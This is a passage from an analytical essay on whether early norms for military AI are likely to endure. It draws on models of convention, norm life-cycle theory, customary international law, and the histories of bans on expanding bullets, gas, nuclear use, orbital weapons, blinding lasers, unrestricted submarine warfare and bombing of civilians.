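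*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) presents a different model, in which a group can abandon an established convention. People repeatedly play a coordination game, where each does best by matching what others do. Each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete sample of past behaviour, but sometimes makes a mistake. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, the group will typically follow one convention almost all of the time over the long run. Occasionally, however, enough mistakes happen close together to move the group to another convention.

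The convention that lasts may not be the best one. Suppose two rival navies operate uncrewed boats that can either broadcast their identity or stay silent. If both broadcast, they avoid accidents and each scores 4. A boat that broadcasts alone gives away its position and scores 0. A silent boat scores 3 whatever the other does. A commander who judges by the last ten encounters will broadcast only if the other side did so in at least eight of them. Three lapses in ten encounters are enough to end a habit of broadcasting, but it takes eight mistaken broadcasts to end a habit of silence. If mistakes are rare, eight close together are far less likely than three, so the navies will spend most of their time silent, even though both would be better off if both broadcast.

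In the United States, the norm of retiring at 65 outlasted the reason for it. Social security originally encouraged people to retire at 65, but in the early 1960s Congress changed the law so that expected benefits were essentially the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65. According to *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015), retirements still bunched at 65 until well into the 1990s because people had come to think of it as the normal age. Other factors may also have contributed, such as Medicare, the public health insurance that starts at 65. Norms can also change suddenly. Young's example is foot binding in China, which was the norm for many centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation.

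Whether one norm or several take hold also depends on who deals with whom. Young describes an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which 24 to 96 people, paired anonymously over 25 rounds, earned a reward whenever both partners gave the same name to a face in a picture. In a typical run where each person met only four neighbours, several local conventions had formed by round 10. In one where anyone could meet anyone, one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24. Militaries train and share data mostly within alliances, which is closer to the version with neighbours. This is another reason to expect several durable norms for military AI instead of one.

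This work supports the claim that norms can last a long time, but it does not establish that they last for decades. Young's theorem describes the long run without specifying a number of years, and he notes that such models do not directly predict how quickly a real group will settle on a norm. They also assume a population so large that no single member can steer it, whereas there are fewer than 200 states, and a handful of them account for most military AI. In small groups, Young writes, one prominent member may be able to shift everyone to a new norm by setting a public example. But prominent members also have the most to lose if the attempt fails, which is one reason he gives for the long survival of duelling among the upper classes. The United States could probably change military AI norms faster than any other country, but it also has more invested in the present ones than most.

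### When a rule becomes common sense

The players in these models care only about what others do, but people also argue about what others ought to do. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) makes those arguments central. It divides a norm's life cycle into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argues that governments follow the norm for different reasons at each stage.

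During emergence, governments adopt a norm mostly for domestic political reasons, under pressure from advocates known as norm entrepreneurs. The norm depends on its sponsors and can be dropped if they lose an election. If a critical mass of states accepts it, a cascade begins. Finnemore and Sikkink explain that states with no domestic campaign for the norm now adopt it because their leaders want legitimacy, don't want to stand out and dislike being shamed. This support lasts only as long as governments care what the others think, so an important state can badly weaken the norm by defecting openly without consequences. By the internalisation stage, people follow the norm without considering the alternatives. This should be the most durable stage, because few people would still think of proposing a change.

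Meaningful human control is still at the first stage internationally. A cascade needs key actors as well as a critical mass of states. Stop Killer Robots' count has reached 98 states, but the United States and Russia have held out. Sweijs and Romansky argue that norms spread more easily when important states can agree to them, others can verify compliance and someone can enforce them. Human control is hard to verify because an outsider watching a drone strike usually can't tell whether a person chose the target.

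Permissive norms may skip the early stages. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that when people have thoroughly internalised a norm, conforming to it provokes no reaction. Automated missile defence seems to have reached that point without a campaign or a cascade of declarations. Nobody had to win an argument for the norm, so opponents had no natural occasion to organise against it.

### From habit to law

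Customary law can make a practice even harder to abandon, because it binds states that never signed a treaty. The UN International Law Commission's 2018 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* requires both a general practice and its acceptance as law. An army that keeps people in charge of targeting because its generals distrust the software contributes to the practice but not to its acceptance as law. To contribute to that acceptance, its government would have to show that it regards human control as a legal obligation.

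The best-known test for when a practice becomes customary law comes from the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a method of drawing seabed boundaries in a 1958 treaty had since become custom, and so bound West Germany even though it had never ratified the treaty. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1969. It held that a customary rule can form within a short time, but only if practice during that time is extensive and virtually uniform, includes the states whose interests are specially affected, and shows a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved.

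A customary ban on autonomous weapons would fail this test today, since major military powers neither follow such a rule nor accept that they should. How much their objections count depends on which states are "specially affected". If these are the states that build and fight with such weapons, a few governments nearly have a veto. If they also include the states where the weapons will be used, those governments' objections count for less. The judgment did not define "specially affected" for weapons, so lawyers on each side can choose the reading that suits them.

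A state can also avoid being bound by a rule that does form, by being a persistent objector. It has to object while the rule is still developing, make the objection clear and known to other states, and keep it up. A state that first objects after the rule has formed remains bound. Timing therefore matters in law for a reason unrelated to increasing returns. A government can object early by making a diplomatic statement, but once the rule has formed, its main options are to negotiate an exception by treaty or to break the rule and hope that enough other states do the same to change the custom.

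A state that relies on a permissive norm has much less to prove, because a practice is allowed by default where no rule forbids it. For decision-support systems, custom of either kind will probably form slowly, because armies rarely disclose how they use targeting software and governments rarely need to explain what they think the law requires of it.

### Does usefulness decide anyway?

Realists, who explain international relations mainly by power, would say all of this mistakes the effect for the cause. They think states do what their power allows and their defence requires in security affairs, and norms only describe the result. States ban weapons they don't much want and permit the ones they need. On this view, a restriction looks durable only because no powerful state has yet had a reason to break it.

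Much of the record on military AI fits this view, including the Lima statement and China's offer to ban weapons that few commanders would buy. Missile speed alone can explain why automated air defence has lasted.

Some realists take a broader view. Finnemore and Sikkink note that Hans Morgenthau, a founder of realism, wrote extensively about how morality and international law limit the use of power. They trace the narrower view to the late 1970s and 1980s, when realists borrowed from economics and tended to define states' interests in purely material terms.

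Their reply is constructivist, meaning that it treats states' interests as partly the product of shared ideas. They argue that calculation and norms are compatible, because people calculate in order to change what others want and regard as acceptable. As evidence that norms exist apart from behaviour, they cite the United States' explanations of why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against the mines. The explanations are good evidence that American officials recognised the norm, but poor evidence that it restrained them, since they were explaining why they would go on using the mines. To answer the realist, a constructivist needs cases in which a state passed up a weapon that would have helped it, and the place to look for them is the history of older weapons.

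Early choices could last even if the realists are right that military utility drives decisions. Arthur's buyers care only about their own payoff, yet they lock themselves in because earlier purchases have changed which option is most useful. An army that has spent 15 years training, equipping and organising itself for one way of using AI may find that way more useful in battle mainly because of those 15 years, and keep it for that reason.

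Whether an early choice lasts depends on how large the difference in utility is. A military that prefers B by 30 units, instead of 3, will still choose B unless A leads by more than 60 adopters. If one way of using AI wins battles and another loses them, armies will probably switch, even if their allies, lawyers and training schools are used to the old way. An early choice is much more likely to survive where the difference is small, or where nobody can measure it until there is a war.

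## Why have some weapons norms lasted for generations?

Armies have kept a few kinds of weapons off the battlefield for more than a century, through two world wars and many changes of government. This restraint challenges the realist view that states follow norms only when it serves their interests, but only if the weapons were useful. If armies barely wanted them, this history is weak evidence that early rules on military AI will last.

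*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu law to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Its summary has 44 entries, including three ancient prohibitions whose effect nobody knows. Of the other 41, 29 had at least some success, while 12 failed outright, lasted only briefly, or worked for a time and then collapsed. The entries overlap (chemical weapons appear in four), so they are not independent tests.

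In their account, a restriction works when states want it and can carry it out. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people find it. Carrying it out is easier when the line between what is allowed and what isn't is clear, forces can obey the rules in practice, states can see whether others are complying, and only a few states need to cooperate. Whether the agreement was legally binding seems to have made little or no difference.

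### Two kinds of bullet

In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, for blowing up ammunition stores. A version from 1867 could explode inside a person. Russia then called a conference on these bullets, and in 1868 the European powers agreed in St Petersburg to renounce explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

Armies no longer follow the agreement's 400-gram limit, but they have largely kept to its purpose. They routinely fire tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding bullets meant for equipment, all of which are lighter than the limit allows. But they have not commonly used bullets designed to explode inside the body, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

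The ban on expanding bullets, adopted at the Hague conference of 1899, is harder to explain. These bullets flatten or open inside the body and make a larger wound. Police forces use them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the extra injury therefore has a purpose, which undercuts the argument that it is needless. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration and denies that the ban has become customary law, although the Red Cross maintains that it has. American forces have used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations, but they generally go without them.

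The 1899 ban on expanding bullets in war may be the best example of a locked-in weapons norm. Governments often choose these bullets for policing, which the ban doesn't cover, even though they deny them to their soldiers. But armies give up little by following the ban. A somewhat better rifle bullet rarely decides a battle, so no army has had to choose between keeping the ban and losing a war.

### How a broken ban helped the next one

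The 1899 conference also banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed one, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't expect it to matter.

The declaration failed in the first major war. Near Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles. That was a correct reading of the text, but Germany had already tried gas shells twice without success. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead.

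In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that the broken rule against gas made the next one possible. After the war, chemical companies and gas warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. Opponents of gas repeated the same claims, and the campaign backfired by creating pressure for a ban.

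At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on first use, although he would have settled for less if other delegations had resisted strongly. The others agreed because the clause appeared to repeat terms already in the Hague declaration and the Versailles treaty, and because it would not stop them from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

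Price and Tannenwald think states would probably not have agreed to the interwar bans without the 1899 Hague declaration. If so, this is a kind of path dependence that Arthur's model of increasing returns does not capture well. Nobody had invested anything in the declaration or learned to work with it. It helped later negotiators by letting them present a new restriction as an old one.

### The war in which armies held back

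The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons but allowed states to keep them, and many governments declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first. When the Second World War began, the major powers all had chemical weapons. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust, but the major powers hardly used it against one another in battle.

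Fear of retaliation explains a good deal of this restraint. Scharre and Lamberth add that commanders had learned from the First World War that gas would not change the outcome. But Price and Tannenwald point out that the United States didn't use gas in the Pacific, even though Japan could not credibly threaten to retaliate in kind and gas would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. They also argue that governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs because diplomats had spent decades establishing gas as a special threshold.

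Lack of preparation is another part of their explanation. The armed forces of 1939 were not ready to fight with gas, and the major studies credit moral and legal opposition with keeping it from becoming a standard weapon. On this account, much of the norm's effect came years before any commander had to decide whether to use gas, because it shaped what armies trained to do. This is some of the best evidence that an early norm can shape later military choices. But the evidence is limited, because the United States did consider using gas in its planned invasion of Japan, and the norm might have collapsed if the war had lasted another year.

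### Violations, and what followed

Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used them in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Syria's government used them in its civil war. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* observes that somebody has used these weapons in almost every decade since their introduction.

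The victims of chemical attacks usually had little ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald describe a norm that developed among states that called themselves civilised and gave weaker protection to those outside the group. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. A realist would say that Italy used gas because Ethiopia had none. Both explanations fit the violations, so cases where an army held back without fearing retaliation are better evidence for the norm. Price and Tannenwald list several, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea and Vietnam. Vietnam is a doubtful example, since American forces used large amounts of tear gas there.

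Public justifications for using gas have changed more than behaviour has. In the 1920s Senator David Reed could argue publicly that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then said it supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend itself. No government now has much interest in defending gas as a normal weapon, as one would expect if governments had internalised the norm.

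States tightened the law after some of the worst violations. In 1993, five years after the Iran–Iraq war ended, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts the convention as one of only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since 1945 with verification requirements. By 2022, the convention's members had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles under inspection, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023.

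*Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that the large gas attack in Syria in August 2013 was strengthening the norm against chemical weapons. Both sides denied responsibility, governments and newspapers condemned the attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining, and American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not remove it from power.

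Disarmament has also changed how the norm is enforced. In 1940 an army that used gas could expect gas in return. Now that most states have destroyed their stocks, a violator instead risks sanctions, airstrikes or disgrace, which depend on other governments being willing to act. The norm is more firmly established in law than it was in 1940, but it may be easier to break against a victim without powerful allies.

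### Nuclear weapons: taboo, deterrence or prudence

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is the most important case, because nobody doubts that nuclear weapons are effective.

Nuclear weapons carried no taboo at first. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the military treated the attacks as a continuation of the firebombing that had already destroyed much of urban Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many atomic bombs as were ready.

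Tannenwald argues, in the chapter with Price and in her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, that Americans came to see nuclear weapons as disproportionate and at odds with their idea of their own country. She and Price write that deterrence cannot explain the first decade of non-use, because the United States then had a near-monopoly. It did not use the bomb during crises in Berlin, Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait. In 1991 American officials effectively ruled out nuclear use against Iraq, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a small one might have worked well in the desert. The stigma covers small nuclear weapons as well as large ones, which is hard to explain if people object only to the amount of destruction.

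The Eisenhower administration's failed attempt to end the taboo on nuclear weapons comes close to the kind of evidence needed to show lock-in. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. That autumn, the administration adopted a policy of considering nuclear weapons to be as available as other munitions. Yet Eisenhower left office in 1961 without having used one, although by then the growing Soviet arsenal was giving his administration other reasons for caution.

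Deterrence is the main rival explanation. It accounts easily for American and Soviet restraint towards each other once both had large arsenals. A defender of deterrence could also argue that it restrained the United States even during the American monopoly, because the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

A third explanation is prudence. In the early years the United States had few bombs and doubted that they would be useful against the available targets in Korea or Indochina. Its allies also objected to their use. The political scientist T. V. Paul describes a "tradition" of non-use, in which leaders worry about their reputation and about setting a precedent for others. Such a tradition is weaker than a taboo, because leaders keep to it only while they judge that it serves their interests. Price and Tannenwald accept that most of these concerns played a part, along with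 luck. They also accept that the United States may never have faced a crisis with its vital interests at stake, which would leave the norm's robustness largely untested.

These explanations make different predictions about accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that might destroy a bunker while killing relatively few civilians. If a taboo on the whole category restrains leaders, they should be about as reluctant to use these weapons as large ones. If leaders are mainly weighing civilian deaths, they should be more tempted to use nuclear weapons as accuracy improves and yields fall.

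A perfect record over several generations doesn't by itself show that a norm is very safe. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without any. At the same annual rate, the chance of at least one use in the next 20 years would be 18%.

A permissive norm has lasted as long as the restraint on using nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers still own these weapons, plan for their use and threaten to use them, and most of their allies treat this as normal.

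### What the public will support

Researchers have tried to measure the taboo directly by asking people when they would use nuclear weapons. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave a national sample of Americans a news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. A nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, and the researchers randomly varied the chance for a conventional strike. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both. About 19% of participants preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional strike was equally likely to succeed, and about 51% did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. Opponents of nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies, which is much closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

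Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which used a national sample surveyed in 2015. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades. The president must choose between continuing the invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% of participants preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. At two million deaths, about 48% still preferred it, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it. In another version, conventional bombing would kill the 100,000 civilians, and about two-thirds of participants preferred to attack the city. That is roughly ten points more than the 56% who preferred the nuclear bomb, a small difference that is one measure of how much extra aversion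 the word "nuclear" produced.

Schwartz (2024) examined whether foreign opinion might restrain a government from using nuclear weapons. American officials have long assumed that it might. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, predicted that doubts about the justice of a nuclear war would be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe, than in the United States. According to a summary in Lawfare, the study's experiments in the United States and India found that support for a nuclear attack was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out than when the participants' own government did. Between 37% and 54% of participants supported nuclear use by foreign countries. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so the experiments did not test deterrence.

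There are reasonable objections to this method. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complained that earlier experiments used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and built their own around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's security research centre, CISAC, reports that Americans' attitudes shift with the arguments they meet in the press, which suggests that a single survey measures something rather unstable. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, is harsher. It grants that the evidence is impressive but finds the literature "theoretically problematic" in ways that obscure why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons.

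The surveys weaken Tannenwald's argument because she and Price trace the taboo mainly to American domestic politics and identity. Presidents, who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, might still feel bound by a norm that most voters would let them break. If ordinary Americans will accept two million civilian deaths to save 20,000 soldiers, the restraint must now rest largely with officials, officers and allies. A smaller group like that could change its mind faster than a whole society.

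### Rules written before the weapons arrived

Two agreements are closer in timing to what AI negotiators hope to do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and weapons of any kind from the Moon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union mattered at the time, and both already had ground-based missiles that could reach each other's cities.

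The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but allows conventional weapons there. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union armed a space station, Salyut 3, with a cannon. China and Russia proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space in 2008, but the United States rejected it. Both the ban and the gap in it have now lasted 59 years.

The 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit may face its first hard test. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. Russia also vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. If the reports are right, the ban held for more than half a century partly because no country had a strong enough reason to break it.

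In the early 1990s, armies were close to being able to blind enemy soldiers permanently with lasers. CCW members banned such weapons in 1995, before anyone had fielded them widely, and armies have kept to the ban. The reason for the ban is a little odd, since the law permits killing the same soldiers. It probably survives because it is so narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use dazzlers that blind people temporarily and point lasers at sensors and targets. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules for new weapons last longer when they concern what a weapon is meant to do, because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details, as the 400-gram limit of 1868 shows.

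### Cheap norms survive

The following table applies Scharre and Lamberth's criteria to the cases above and to a possible rule that a person must choose each target. The ratings are rough.

| Rule | Clear line? | Military value given up | Can rivals see a breach? | States whose cooperation matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expanding bullets | Yes | Small | Often, from wounds and captured rounds | Most armies |
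| No chemical weapons | Yes | Moderate, higher against people without masks | Use often; stockpiles only through inspection | Many |
| No nuclear use | Yes | Large | Immediately | Nine nuclear powers |
| No mass-destruction weapons in orbit | Yes | Small in 1967 | Partly | Two in 1967, more now |
| No blinding lasers | Mostly | Small | Often, from injuries | Armies with advanced lasers |
| A person chooses each target | Disputed | Large and probably growing | Rarely | Many |

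Most of the weapons norms that survived required states to give up little, which makes them a biased sample for predicting whether a new norm will last. Suppose states adopt 100 bans, half on weapons they hardly want and half on weapons they value, and that 90% of the first group survive but only 10% of the second. Fifty bans survive, and 45 of them cover weapons that states hardly wanted. A historian who studied only those fifty could easily conclude that bans last, even though a new ban on a valuable weapon would have a one in ten chance of surviving. The real bias is probably worse, because states seldom agree to ban valuable weapons.

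Scharre and Lamberth argue that useful weapons can be banned, though they concede that many successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. The threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim, yet most armies have given up gas. I think they are right about gas, but it is least useful against well-equipped enemies, and that is also where the ban has held best.

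An older comparison, between England and Japan, avoids part of the selection problem because both countries restricted the same weapon. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade the English to own guns unless they earned at least £100 a year. He dropped the rule 20 years later, when England went to war with France. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmaking under state control from 1607 and let it dwindle to a few hundred guns a year. Firearms remained marginal there for about 250 years. The shoguns had pacified the country and had no dangerous neighbours, so there were hardly any battles in which guns would have helped. The norm lasted until a foreign threat appeared in 1853, when an American squadron sailed into Tokyo Bay. Within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

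### What AI rules share with the survivors

Like England, the states now building military AI have capable rivals, and several are at war or expect to be. Scharre and Lamberth's other criteria are not much more encouraging for a broad rule on human control. Every soldier can understand "no gas", but "no AI" would cover maintenance schedules and image processing, and human control comes in degrees. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others broke down in wartime, and a rule that allowed some machine decisions but not others would be more like those rules than like the gas ban.

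The nuclear analogy is weakest on verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to illustrate the kind of physical measurement that AI lacks, one that experts on both sides would accept. Even an inspector who examined a drone's software would learn only what it was running that day, because the owner could update it afterward.

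Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies are driving AI development, that AI needs far less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. They still use nuclear arms control as their main model because it has the longest record of hostile powers checking up on each other. That record became less reassuring when New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

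States could make an AI rule easier to check by basing it on something visible. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of prohibiting all small armed drones, regardless of their software. That would give inspectors and enemies a clear line, but armies would sacrifice far more than under a ban on autonomous drones alone, since they would lose remotely piloted ones too. With AI, the features that helped older norms last tend to conflict with each other.

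A few narrower rules look more promising. A rule requiring human control over nuclear launch would draw a fairly clear line, involve nine states and require them to give up little, although rivals could not see a violation. China has said it would accept a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can stop, and states would give up little under that rule too. Such rules could easily last for decades, for the same reasons as the ban on blinding lasers. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has argued that the laser protocol is nonetheless a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons in general, and the greater military value of autonomous weapons is reason enough to agree.

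BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a history programme, gives Price's explanation for the chemical norm: the longer these weapons existed without being used, the more people believed that nobody should ever use them. The same could be said of nuclear weapons. But armies already use AI to propose targets and intercept missiles, and each further year of use is likely to strengthen acceptance instead of restraint.

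## Why have other weapons norms collapsed?

Most of the weapons norms that lasted required armies to give up little that they valued. Between the world wars, governments also tried to restrain the use of submarines and bombers, which their forces valued far more, and both efforts collapsed during the Second World War. The failure of the submarine rules is harder to reconcile with the idea that early norms endure, because those rules were clear, widely accepted and legally binding.

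### A place of safety for the crew

Under the older law of naval war, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship generally had to stop and search it, and could sink it only after getting the people on board to safety. A cruiser could do this, but a submarine was cramped, easy to damage on the surface, and safe mainly while hidden. The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, quoted in the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Warfare vs. Enemy Merchant Shipping*, pointed out that a submarine had no crew to spare for a captured ship and no way to take passengers off a ship it wanted to sink.

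German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the war in 1917. Afterwards the naval powers tried to restore the old rule. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 never took effect, but Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships. They could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was close enough, given the weather.

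The rest of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. That November the powers restated it word for word in a separate protocol and invited other states to join. Germany joined within weeks. By the time war began in 1939, the main naval powers on both sides had accepted the rule.

Germany took less than five months to abandon most of it. The judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, reproduced on the history site PHDN, lists the orders. On 21 September 1939, Germany allowed U-boats to attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel. On 17 October, it ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. In early January it allowed unrestricted attacks on all ships in part of the North Sea, and on 18 January it extended this to any waters near enemy coasts where it could pretend that a mine had done the damage. American, Italian,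 Japanese and Soviet ships were exempt.

The British Admiralty made the rule harder to keep by arming merchant ships, having them report submarines by radio, and announcing on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. The 1936 protocol protected merchant ships on the assumption that they would behave like civilians, but a U-boat captain who surfaced to give a warning now risked being shelled or rammed.

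The United States moved faster. On 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet's review of Joel Ira Holwitt's book *Execute Against Japan* gives the time of the order as 5:52 p.m. in Washington. The Naval Submarine League's review adds that Admiral Thomas Hart, the commander in Asia, had issued a similar order more than two hours earlier without consulting anyone. Officers had been planning such a campaign while navy lawyers were still arguing over the instructions for following the rules. American submarines went on to sink more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships.

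### Guilty, but not punished for it

The Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats and later the whole German navy. It did not hold him guilty for attacking armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors.

Dönitz's lawyers argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges allowed that this might be true, but held that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship go. Even so, they based none of his sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, and he served ten years for other crimes. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had fought an unrestricted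 campaign in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

The 1936 London protocol on submarine warfare is still in force and has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*. Its rule remains law even though the major navies ignored it in the one war that tested it thoroughly.

### Bombing, where the rules were weak from the start

The Hague conference of 1899 placed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the time limit. He thought that balloons were still too inaccurate to be useful, but that better ones might one day decide a battle at its critical point and so save lives.

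A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, to last until a third conference, which never met. Germany, France, Japan and Italy did not join. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, on Ottoman forces in Libya.

Lawyers from six countries drafted a fuller set of rules at The Hague in 1922–23. The rules would have outlawed bombing to terrorise civilians and limited attacks to listed kinds of military target. Crews would have had to spare any target they couldn't hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. No government adopted the draft as a treaty. At the disarmament conference of the early 1930s, Britain wanted to keep bombing as a police measure in remote parts of its empire. People also disagreed about whether bombing cities was wrong, since some argued that the threat of it would prevent wars or end them quickly.

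On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month. The Royal Air Force mostly avoided German cities until May 1940, when it began attacking industrial targets there after Germany bombed Rotterdam. Germany began sustained raids on London that September.

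Poor accuracy then pushed Britain further. In August 1941 an official study of bombing photographs found that only about one in three crews thought to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Since its bombers could not reliably find a factory at night, Britain had to stop bombing or choose larger targets. In February 1942 the government told its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 and killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night.

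### Legro's three measures

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro used these cases to test whether stronger norms produce more restraint. His 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?* compared the interwar rules on submarines, bombing and chemical weapons. A common mistake in such work is to call a norm strong because states obeyed it, and then to explain their obedience by the norm's strength. Legro avoided this by rating each norm on three qualities that he could judge separately from wartime behaviour:

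- specificity, or how clearly the rule defines what is forbidden;
- durability, or how long it has been in effect and how well it has withstood earlier challenges;
- concordance, or how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy.

The submarine rule was the strongest overall. It was detailed, governments had reaffirmed it after the violations of the First World War, and nearly all the naval powers had signed it. The ban on using gas ranked second because it was simple, but the United States and Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. The norm against bombing civilians was the weakest because governments had not agreed on what counted as a legitimate target and no treaty was devoted to it.

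If these qualities determined restraint, the submarine rule should have held best and the bombing norm worst. This prediction was right about bombing, but the submarine rule collapsed almost at once, while the major powers hardly used gas against one another.

Legro thought each military organisation's culture, meaning its beliefs about how to fight, explained the pattern better. These beliefs shape what an organisation plans, buys and trains for. The German submarine arm saw itself as a force for destroying trade and pressed for looser rules. The Royal Navy was built around battleships and regarded submarines as a minor weapon, so it was slower to lift its own restrictions. The Royal Air Force had believed since the 1920s that it could win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland. No major army was organised around gas, so few generals pushed to use it.

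Legro's comparison of the British and German navies is the most persuasive part of his argument, because both countries had accepted the same rule. The American case fits his argument less well. The prewar United States Navy also centered on battleships and trained its submarines mainly to support the fleet and attack warships, yet it dropped the rule within hours. Japan's dependence on imported oil and raw materials seems to explain that decision better than culture does.

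Culture and norms are also hard to separate. If moral and legal opposition helped keep armies unprepared for gas, as Price and Tannenwald argue, then Legro's explanation for gas partly describes how the norm took effect. The submarine rule would still be a failure, since it did not reach the people writing the war plans.

### Two nuclear treaties

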